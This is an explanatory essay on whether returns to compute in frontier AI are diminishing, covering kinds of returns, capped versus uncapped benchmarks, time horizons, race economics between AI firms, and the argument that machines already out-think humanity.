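# Diminishing returns to compute in frontier AI, and whether machines already think more than humanity

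## Compute, and three kinds of returns

Compute has diminishing returns when each further addition of computing power to an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves it less than the one before. This matters because the leading AI companies have based their plans on adding more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. People disagree sharply about what that growth achieves. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part comes from imprecise language. "Returns" can mean at least three different things, and many people take "diminishing" to mean that the returns have ended.

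### Compute, tokens, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation used to make or run an AI system, and the word can also mean the chips that do the calculation. It is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The largest training run in Epoch AI's figures from July 2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need nearly 16,000 years to do that many operations, and 100,000 of them would need about two months.

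Operations per second don't fully measure a chip's usefulness, because a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory and pass results to neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares hardware on those points as well.

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and companies sell access by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic, costs $40 per million tokens written, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A 750-word answer therefore costs about four cents. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises by 80 cents.

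In training, a computer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. Inference is running the finished model, including any reasoning it writes before it answers. A company pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. For years "more compute" mostly meant bigger training runs. In December 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people now had to count scaling in both training and inference (quoted in Willison, 2024). "Ten times the compute" can therefore mean a training run ten times as large, the same model reasoning ten times as long, or ten times as many copies at work.

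### What "returns" can mean

Technical returns are the gain in a model's measured ability from more compute. Intellectual returns are the new knowledge or solved problems that come from more machine thinking. Financial returns are the revenue from compute relative to its cost.

The three kinds of returns can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company spends ten times as much on its next model. The model beats the old one on every test, but rivals match it within months and prices fall. The company never recovers the cost, so the financial returns are terrible despite the good technical returns. The following year the company trains nothing new. Revenue still doubles as customers find more uses for the existing model, whose abilities haven't changed. Nearly all of this use is email and homework, which helps the users but adds nothing to human knowledge. Then a mathematician spends a few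 hundred dollars running the same model on an open problem, and it finds a proof. Intellectual returns jump, though test scores stay the same and revenue barely changes.

Fable 5.2 illustrates part of this. Mowshowitz reports that it solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and Anthropic sells it for considerably less per token than the model it replaced. Whether Anthropic earns more or less as a result depends on how many more tokens customers buy and how much those tokens cost to serve.

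### Marginal and average

The average return is the total gain divided by the total spending, and the marginal return is the gain from the next unit of spending. Scott Sumner, an economist writing at Econlib, imagines someone who absorbs ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. He doubts that this reader would end up knowing even twice as much. Suppose the reader's knowledge exactly doubles, and count what the reader learned from the first ten books as one unit. The average gain per book falls from a tenth of a unit to about a fifty-fifth, while each of the later hundred books adds only a hundredth. Because marginal returns fall faster than average ones, an investment can have an excellent overall return even when the next purchase would be a waste.

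METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured something close to this in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of effort for each one-percent speedup, a figure METR calls very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run on the same task and estimated the budget at which AI and humans achieve the same improvement for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the AI is the better value only below that budget. Average returns are equal at that point, but the AI's marginal return has already fallen below the human one because its curve flattens as the budget grows. A manager trying to get the most improvement for the money would therefore switch to people somewhat earlier.

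### Diminishing returns without a plateau

Suppose ability equals the base-10 logarithm of compute, and one dollar buys one unit of compute. Then $100 million buys an ability of 8, $1 billion buys 9 and $10 billion buys 10. Every tenfold increase in compute adds one point, so the ninth point costs an extra $900 million and the tenth an extra $9 billion. Ability has no ceiling, but spending a year's world economic output, somewhat over $100 trillion, would raise it only a little past 14.

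Diminishing returns differ from a plateau, where more input yields almost nothing further. The difference becomes clear as compute grows over time, though it may seem unimportant to a buyer with a fixed budget. If compute grows fivefold every year, ability in the toy case rises by 0.7 points every year until compute stops growing, whereas on a plateau it would barely rise.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, holds a view close to the toy case. He wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He sees no reason for investment to slow, because he also thinks the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If each step multiplies the cost by 10 and the value by 20, the financial return doubles with every step, but if the value is multiplied by only 5, the return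 halves. The technical returns are the same in both cases. Altman gives figures for how fast AI gets cheaper, but none for the growth in value, on which his conclusion depends.

### Why the vertical axis decides the verdict

The toy models next take a test with a maximum score of 100%. Scores on such tests tend to follow an S-shaped curve called a logistic, which Epoch AI fits to real benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). In the table, a model with an ability of 8 gets half the questions right. The last column shows how many steps of a job the model has a 50% chance of completing in a row without a mistake, if its test score is its chance of getting each step right.

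| Compute | Ability | Score on capped test | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8 | 50% | 1 |
| $1 billion | 9 | 73% | 2 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 88% | 5 |
| $100 billion | 11 | 95% | 14 |
| $1 trillion | 12 | 98% | 38 |
| $10 trillion | 13 | 99.3% | 103 |

The models are the same in every column. With each tenfold increase in compute, their ability rises by the same amount, their test score rises by less and less, and their task length rises by more and more.

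The last column uses a rule from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can finish a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a short test, but at s = 50% it lengthens the feasible task from about 69 steps to about 693. The rule assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects one.

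Sinha and colleagues asked real models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but the larger ones kept going for many more turns. Accuracy per step fell along the way, because models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier ones. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the next-best model.

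Capped scores lie behind many reports of a wall. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, starts from the complaint that compute grows ten- to a hundredfold while accuracy barely moves. An older projection by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, has the same shape. Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%; $1 billion would reach about 80%, and $1 trillion only 90%. In marginal terms the price of one percentage point climbs from $9 million to $180 million and then to about $100 billion. Those are real diminishing returns, but a pass rate would have to flatten near the top even if the underlying skill did not. (Actual pass rates had already beaten the projection, CSET adds, because users found cleverer ways to apply existing models.)

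The best-known uncapped scale is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR times paid professionals on tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

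Time horizons are not a truer measure of ability than test scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that, on METR's own tasks, each extra 6 percentage points of raw score goes with about one doubling of the time horizon. The steady line and the explosive curve therefore contain nearly the same information on different scales. Treating hours as units of ability also gives odd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so a single version update would count as a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Doublings are not equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Still, employers pay for labour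 by the hour, so task length may be a sensible scale for financial returns even if it is a poor one for ability.

Sometimes two scales give different results because they measure different things. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of its models, which is roughly how badly each one predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on this measure, although almost three years separate them. Over that period the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a factor of 90. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer, and perplexity does not measure the effect of either. Perplexity has since improved a great deal, up to GPT-6.2.

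The time horizon is also hard to measure at the high end. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The scale has no formal cap, but it has one in practice once testers run out of hard tasks. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the growing difficulty of measurement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar. METR replies that the 80% horizon, though shorter, has followed a very similar trend, but nobody has good data at 99%.

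Models do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that models reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks more than thirty times as long. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour research tasks.

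### What would count as a setback

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and Sumner took the news as a sign of diminishing returns. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments at Econlib that this was true but already known in the field: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Developers had measured the rate of decline and designed their models around it. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, on Gwern's site, defines a real setback as results worse than the known curve predicts. In the toy case, a $10 billion model with an ability of 10 matches the curve, even if it looks like poor value. A $10 billion model with an ability of 9.5 is a setback, because about $3 billion should have been enough to reach that level.

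Gwern also listed possible explanations for the trouble with Orion. The training run might have been only ten times larger than GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations had grown a hundredfold, in which case a modest gain would be no surprise. The model might predict text less well than expected from the scaling curve. It might predict text as well as expected but not improve on hard tests, or improve on the tests without impressing users. A headline about diminishing returns could describe any of these, but only some are bad news for further scaling.

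One view is that the continued spending is profitable and that whoever leads will take most of the market. A rival view is that intellectual returns have levelled off, since AI systems already do more thinking than all of humanity and the world looks much the same. A third is that progress is real and steady, but only while compute keeps multiplying.

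## The case that spending continues because it pays and the leader takes most

Two beliefs could each lead AI companies to keep buying compute. One is that a better model is worth so much more to customers that it pays for itself. The other is that the company with the best model will take most of the market, so no company can risk falling behind. Either belief could be true without the other. A company with no rivals would keep spending if better models paid for themselves, and companies in a race would keep spending even if better models didn't.

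### How fast value would have to grow

Altman's *Three Observations* argues for the first belief, that spending pays. In the toy model from the last section, where ability is log₁₀ of compute (C), spending can still pay if the value of each added point grows quickly enough. Suppose value is proportional to Cᵏ. Spending ten times as much then adds one point of ability and multiplies value by 10ᵏ and value per dollar by 10ᵏ⁻¹.

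| k | Value after tenfold spending | Value per dollar after one tenfold increase | Value per dollar after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | × 0.03 |
| 0.7 | × 5 | × 0.5 | × 0.13 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.3 | × 20 | × 2 | × 8 |

Returns hold up if k is at least 1 and shrink if it is below 1, but shrinking returns can still justify more spending. In this formula, k is also the ratio of the marginal return to the average return. If k is 0.7 and a company has earned $2 for every dollar spent, the next dollar brings in $1.40, so the company should expand. It should stop at roughly three times its current budget, where the next dollar earns back exactly one dollar. If k is above 1, the formula gives no budget at which the company should stop expanding.

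If k is constant, value grows exponentially with ability. Altman says it grows faster than that, which would mean that k rises as models improve and must eventually pass 1, even if it is below 1 now. But reaching that point might take a model that costs more than any company could raise.

Taken literally, a k above 1 implies that companies should spend everything they can get hold of today. Similarly, in the economic model GATE, the best course is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls this prediction dubious. Because investors are very unsure what the returns will be, Epoch AI expects them to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and look at the results before paying for the next step.

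### What customers would have to be like

For k to reach 1, customers as a group must pay ten times as much for each extra point of ability. If the AI company keeps a constant share of the benefit, the benefit must also be ten times as large.

Longer tasks are the obvious place to look for that kind of growth. In the earlier table, the number of steps a model could complete in a row rose faster and faster, but only by a factor of about 2.7 for each tenfold increase in compute. If customers paid in proportion to the length of the task, k would be 0.43, and value per dollar would fall by nearly three quarters with each tenfold increase. To bring k up to 1, they would have to pay about five times as much for a task twice as long. They might, since an employee still has to finish the job when a model does nine tenths of it, but may not be needed when the model does all of it. Even so, exponential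 growth in task length is not enough by itself to keep value per dollar from falling.

Customers could also buy more of the same thing. Altman observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. For revenue to grow when the price falls tenfold, customers have to buy more than ten times as many tokens, and Altman expects them to. He asks the reader to imagine a million AI software engineers that can handle tasks of up to a couple of days but need a lot of supervision and won't have the biggest new ideas, and similar agents in every field of office work.

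That is a lot of value, but the millionth copy costs as much to run as the first. If every copy is equally useful, value rises in proportion to compute and k is 1, but k is lower if companies give the first copies the best jobs. More copies can therefore sustain returns for a while, but returns will rise only if better models can do work that no number of weaker copies could do.

In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman says that models may someday spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. Suppose a drug company has a problem worth $5 billion. A model slightly too weak to solve it is worth nothing to that company, and a slightly stronger one is worth up to $5 billion. If many such problems are slightly too hard for current models, a small gain in ability can be very valuable. For k to stay high, each generation of models has to solve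 a new set of such problems, worth more in total than the last.

In the same conversation Altman compares AI to electricity and water, which people buy on a meter. It would be harder to get a high k from customers like that, because they pay for quantity, and most would not pay ten times as much for slightly better electricity.

The size of the world economy also limits how long k can stay at 1. If AI sales start at $100 billion a year, three tenfold increases in compute bring them to $100 trillion, nearly all of the world's current output. For k to stay at 1 beyond that, AI would have to make the world economy much larger.

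Meta has offered some evidence that additional compute still pays. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company kept building what it considered an aggressive amount of capacity and then finding profitable uses for more. Many of these uses were in advertising. Chief financial officer Susan Li explained that even very small improvements in ad performance bring in a lot of money because Meta sells so many ads. Small technical gains are worth this much to Meta because it already had billions of users.

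Outside demand is better evidence, since it doesn't rest on Meta's opinion of its own projects. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), other companies were offering to pay significantly more for its compute than Meta had paid. The bidders evidently thought extra compute was worth more than it had cost Meta. But if they were AI developers trying to keep up with rivals, their offers show what compute is worth to a company in a race, which may be much more than it is worth to the people who use AI.

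### The danger of building too little

Executives often defend their spending by comparing the risks of building too little and too much, rather than by forecasting a return. In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, whether the industry was about to overbuild. Pichai answered that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He said data centres last a long time and Google could use spare ones elsewhere in its business. Alphabet's capital spending was then $13 billion a quarter. It had reached $51.4 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

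Zuckerberg made the same comparison on a podcast in September 2025, as *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reported. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If a company planned for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, in five years and it became possible in three, the company would be out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. He also accepted that a collapse like those after the railway and dot-com booms was "definitely a possibility."

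This argument can justify building even when the extra capacity probably won't be needed. Let p be the probability that it will be needed. A company should build if p times the loss from being late is greater than (1 − p) times the loss from overbuilding. If the loss from overbuilding is Zuckerberg's figure of $200 billion and the loss from being late is, say, $1 trillion, the company should build whenever p is above one in six. If it can recover half the value of the unneeded capacity, p only has to be above one in eleven.

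Zuckerberg thinks Meta could recover much of its spending if it built too much compute. On the October 2025 call, he said Meta could use the spare compute to improve its feeds and ads, rent it to others, or slow new construction and grow into what it had already built, with some loss from depreciation. He said on the podcast that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rely on raising more money, which is partly outside their control.

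The weakest assumption is that being late costs $1,000 billion. If it costs only $100 billion, and none of the money spent on overbuilding is recovered, p has to be above two thirds to justify building, and a cautious company would wait. Zuckerberg roughly estimated the cost of overbuilding but not the cost of being late, which depends on how much of the market the leader keeps and whether anyone can catch up.

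The executives sound less convinced that AI will be winner-take-all than their spending suggests. Zuckerberg said on the same call that the company with the best version of each capability would get a large part of its value, but he doubted that one company would be best at all of them. Pichai said in 2024 that the leading models were converging on similar basic capabilities. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October 2026 podcast episode with Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, includes a segment titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all".

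Meta's experience also suggests that latecomers can catch up, though at great expense. Zuckerberg recalled on that podcast that the company had to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models. NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work* reports that Wang said it was "not clear at all" that the models would work. Li had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (quoted in Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). A little over a year after setting up its new AI lab, Meta released a model that its leaders consider comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, being behind in 2025 did not prevent Meta from catching up.

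### A race for a fixed prize

In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie (2026), a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, notes that Altman's logarithm implies diminishing returns. One reason companies may keep spending anyway, he suggests, is that they think even a slightly better model will bring disproportionate rewards, perhaps a monopoly. They may also hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most things at a human level.

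MacKenzie offers these as likely motives and doesn't try to measure them. He also describes a culture in which people learned to trust scale. Neural networks, the technology behind today's models, disappointed researchers for decades, then began to work when given far more compute. Altman has called OpenAI's early confidence that scaling would continue almost religious. People with that history might keep buying compute for some time after it stopped paying off.

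A simple model shows how a race can sustain spending without anybody being irrational or devout. Four equal firms compete for a prize of $1,000 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. (Economists call this a Tullock contest.) Nobody gets their money back. If a firm spends x and its three rivals together spend S, its expected profit in billions of dollars is

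1,000 × x/(x + S) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by 1,000 × S/(x + S)² dollars, and the firm should stop spending more when this falls to one dollar. Since the four firms are equal, S is 3x. The condition becomes 3,000/(16x) = 1, so x is 187.5, meaning each firm spends $187.5 billion and the field spends $750 billion. Each firm has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $250 billion, so it expects a profit of $62.5 billion.

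The prize is $1,000 billion whatever the firms spend. If all four cut their budgets by 90%, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and together they would save $675 billion. But with its rivals at $18.75 billion each, any one firm could raise its chance to 76% by going back up to about $181 billion. The others would have to respond, and all four would end up back at $187.5 billion each.

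So a race can sustain enormous spending even if extra compute adds nothing for the field as a whole, and the spending alone does not show that returns are high. Epoch AI's cautious investors, who check the results before each new step, might not notice the waste. Each of the four firms in the contest expects $1.33 for every dollar it spends, so the waste is visible only in their combined budgets.

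More competitors make the waste worse.

| Equal firms | Each spends | The field spends | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 4 | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

The model's math is the same whether a firm's share of spending determines its chance of taking the whole market or the share of the market it gets. Zuckerberg's doubt that one company will be best at everything is therefore compatible with a race. The model does require that each firm gain at its rivals' expense and that compute decide the result. Altman seems to accept much of the second condition. He told the BlackRock summit that the science of AI would become simple enough to fit on a T-shirt, and that companies would differ perhaps most of all in how much infrastructure they had.

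Diminishing technical returns don't weaken the race either, as long as customers care enough about small leads. In the toy model, a firm with ten times its rival's compute is only one point ahead in ability but is ten times as likely to win. If customers barely noticed a one-point lead, that firm might be only twice as likely to win as its rival, and all four firms would spend much less. They would also spend less if the prize were smaller. In *Three Observations*, Altman says that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people don't think much about transistor companies. The prize for becoming such a company would be modest, and open-weight rivals, whose models anyone can download and run, could shrink it further.

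Reusable data centres, by contrast, increase spending. If each firm can recover half of what it spends, an extra dollar costs it only 50 cents, and each firm's budget doubles to $375 billion. The field then spends $1,500 billion competing for a $1,000 billion prize and still expects to profit, because it recovers half of the money. Pichai and Zuckerberg are right that capacity with other uses is safer for the company that builds it, but in a race that safety encourages every company to build more.

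Removing a company's rivals would show which belief explains its spending. The company would keep buying compute as fast as it could if it believed k was above 1, but would spend almost nothing if it had been buying compute only to win the contest. Nobody can run that experiment, but total sales are a partial substitute. If compute creates value for customers, the total they pay AI companies should rise as compute grows, whereas in a pure contest a company can gain sales only by taking them from another.

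## The case that more machine thinking no longer adds much

Rising sales would show that customers value compute, but not that the extra thinking adds anything to human knowledge. People who hold the rival view can grant AI companies every dollar of their revenue and still argue as follows:

1. AI systems already do more thinking than all people together.
2. If results grew with the amount of thinking, so much of it would have transformed science and the economy.
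3. Science and the economy look much as they did before.
4. Further thinking therefore has low returns.

This argument is informal and has no standard written version, but several writers defend parts of it. Some of their reasons for the conclusion don't depend on counting thoughts.

### Where the premises come from

The first premise goes back to a December 2025 interview with Altman, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Altman guessed that a leading AI company was generating about 10 trillion tokens a day. Eight billion people, at perhaps 20,000 tokens each, would produce 160 trillion a day. He then predicted that one company's models would output "more tokens per day than all of humanity put together", then 10 times as many, then 100 times, as quoted in *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026).

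By Altman's numbers, one company had reached about a sixteenth of humanity's output, so his remark was a forecast. He also apologised for the sloppy figures and called the comparison silly in some ways. It compares what models write with what people say and write, but people never say or write most of what they think. Thompson (2026) projected that all AI models combined would pass humanity's spoken and written words by June 2026, and noted that the human total excludes thinking. The premise is therefore less certain than it sounds, but the rest of the argument can be tested by assuming it is true.

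Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, described the puzzle behind the third premise in July 2026. He thinks machines smarter than people have already arrived. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Yet people still drove to work, scrolled on their phones and collected a paycheck, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Smith quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to a leading model for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends. Sosin expects the model to do better, but still calls its arrival "kind of incremental". Smith also quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for the slow effect. If she is right, thinking may be as valuable as ever, and these frictions are limiting its results.

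Erik Hoel's essay *Bits In, Bits Out*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, may come closest to making the whole argument in print. Hoel reasons that if language models were a new source of intelligence, they should have improved writing first, because they are made from text. Six years after GPT-3, he sees no such improvement. He cites a study of Amazon ratings in which the average book got worse after 2022, the top 1,000 in each category got somewhat better, and the top 100 stayed the same. He expects the same pattern in every other field, so that the 100 best mathematics papers of 2030 won't look spectacularly different from those of 2020.

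That prediction already looks doubtful, since a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture would stand out among the best papers of any year. Mathematics may differ from literature because a proof can be checked in a way that a children's book can't. Hoel's explanation also doesn't fit well with the argument that machines already think more than humanity. He thinks language models are imitators whose output is shallow unless a person guides them. If so, the machines aren't doing much thinking, and we can't learn much about the value of thinking from their modest results.

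### Why one mind may not get much better

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, gave a more theoretical reason in March 2026. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round, and said people wrongly imagine it as a tower that can always grow taller.

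In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell explains that the ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into general knowledge that works in new situations. If a clever person needs 10 examples to learn a rule and the best possible learner needs 8, no machine, however large, could save more than 2 examples. The theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every explanation a computer could express and gives more weight to the simple ones.

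Chollet thinks people are already fairly close to the bound. As evidence, Towell cites their score of about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test learning from very few examples. But a high score on puzzles that people wrote for people doesn't show how far they are from a theoretical optimum, or whether the best possible learner would need 8 examples or 2.

Chollet grants that machines also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these benefits from external tools. Towell calls this the weakest point in the argument, and he seems to be right. Someone with 500 variables written in a notebook can still think about only seven or so at once. There are more than a quadrillion ways to choose seven variables out of 500, and a pattern involving fifty of them might not show up in any group of seven. Towell's example is AlphaFold,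 Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Thousands of parts of a protein can affect one another, and decades of human work with supercomputers had not solved the problem before AlphaFold.

Chollet's bound limits what machine thinking can add only if "people with tools" excludes people with AlphaFold. He could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool because people built it, but then the bound would only affect whether people or machines get the credit.

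Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is best at every possible problem. This argument is less convincing, because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including endless ones with no pattern, while the real world has patterns. A mind could be close to the best at nearly everything people care about without contradicting the theorem.

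Even if Chollet is right about the bound, it limits how good one mind can be, not the value of having more minds. A power station that turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity can never double its efficiency, but two such stations generate twice as much electricity as one.

Smith makes essentially this argument in his first reply in Noahpinion. The number of human minds depends on a falling birth rate, whereas anyone with money can build another data centre and run more copies of a model. He compares this to finding a way to manufacture more land in any city. Even if no machine were smarter than a person, society could reinvest part of its output each year in more machine minds, and in robots for the physical work, until every person directed many of them.

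The fact that AIs can be copied is a reply to Chollet's argument but not to the humanity argument, because the first premise of the humanity argument already counts the copies. If machines really do as much thinking as eight billion people, Smith's army of copies already exists, and we still need an explanation for why the world looks the same.

### Tasks where better thinking hardly helps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists quoted by Noahpinion, doubt that performance can rise far above the human level in most fields. Machines far outperform people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal there. In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster can remove because it comes from chance in the events themselves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting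 events such as elections, particularly people who work in teams with simple software.

A standard way of scoring forecasts shows what they mean. Say a candidate has a 70% chance of winning given everything anyone knows, and a forecaster says 60%. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. On average it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.22.

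If an event has a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster says 60%, the forecast's expected Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) is 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and average 0.21. Perfect intelligence would therefore remove less than 5% of the error, and no amount of further thinking could remove the remaining 0.21.

But the irreducible part of the error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that some unread local reports would show whether the race is one of the 90% kind or the 50% kind, and that the two are equally likely. A forecaster who read them would have an average error of 0.17. In this example, reading the reports reduces the error four times as much as perfect reasoning about the old information did. Machines are good at reading everything, so more machine thinking can still help with a task where smarter thinking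 would add little.

In his second reply, Smith develops this point with the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He argues that nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees, some of whom don't know they are using them. Chinese refiners of rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) built up similar know-how over four decades. Smith imagines American refiners recording everything their workers and machines do, so that AI could suggest small improvements, track which ones work and suggest more. That would mostly require speed and the ability to process a lot of data.

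In an objection quoted by Noahpinion, Sosin describes human knowledge as a sparse set of facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, known facts are a reliable guide to what lies between them and answers are easy to verify, so good reasoning can be "close to godlike". Elsewhere, the limit is how much can be observed and tested in the real world, because a smarter reasoner fills gaps faster and better but "doesn't produce new facts".

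Sosin is right that a refinery's chemistry can't be discovered by thinking alone. But somebody has to choose which experiments to run, and better choices produce more facts per experiment. In Smith's refinery, those facts then improve the next round of thinking. The plant still limits the speed, because better thinking doesn't make a week-long trial any shorter. Sosin's point therefore supports only the conclusion that more thinking has low returns where nobody gathers facts to go with it, which is narrower than what the humanity argument needs.

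Smith adds that some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends them by about twenty. These returns are logarithmic, like those in the toy model of ability and compute, and greater intelligence doesn't change them as long as the goal is prediction.

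His third reply is that much of what looks hopeless may fall between simple laws and chaos. Linguists spent decades looking for the rules behind human communication, with frustrating results. Then language models learned to converse, although nobody can fully explain how they do it. Smith calls such regularities "cloud laws", which are real enough to use but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He suggests that economics, plasma physics and turbulence might have them too.

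They might, but language was an unusually favourable case, because people had already written trillions of words for models to learn from. Finding a complicated pattern usually takes a lot of data, but quarterly figures for US GDP go back only to 1947, a little over 300 numbers. Turbulence looks more promising than economics, since researchers can run as many experiments and simulations as they can pay for. Protein folding, Towell's example, is some evidence that cloud laws exist outside language.

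### What the limits of scaling would show

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI every five years. Its November 2026 report seems at first to support the conclusion. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks that the main advances of the past five years came from building models with ever more compute and data. It thinks developers are now running short of new, high-quality data, and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel also finds no sign of AI in macroeconomic data or company returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way".

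The last finding supports the third premise, but the panel's view of what comes next goes against the conclusion. The panel expects progress from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. More time to reason means more machine thinking, which has low returns according to the humanity argument. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) also lists among the panel's takeaways that the past five years' pace was unprecedented. If that pace continues, the panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising.

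The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual review from Stanford HAI, the institute that houses AI100, states that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". It cites, for example, a coding test on which scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The two Stanford reports are compatible if bigger training runs are becoming less effective at improving models while other methods are working well.

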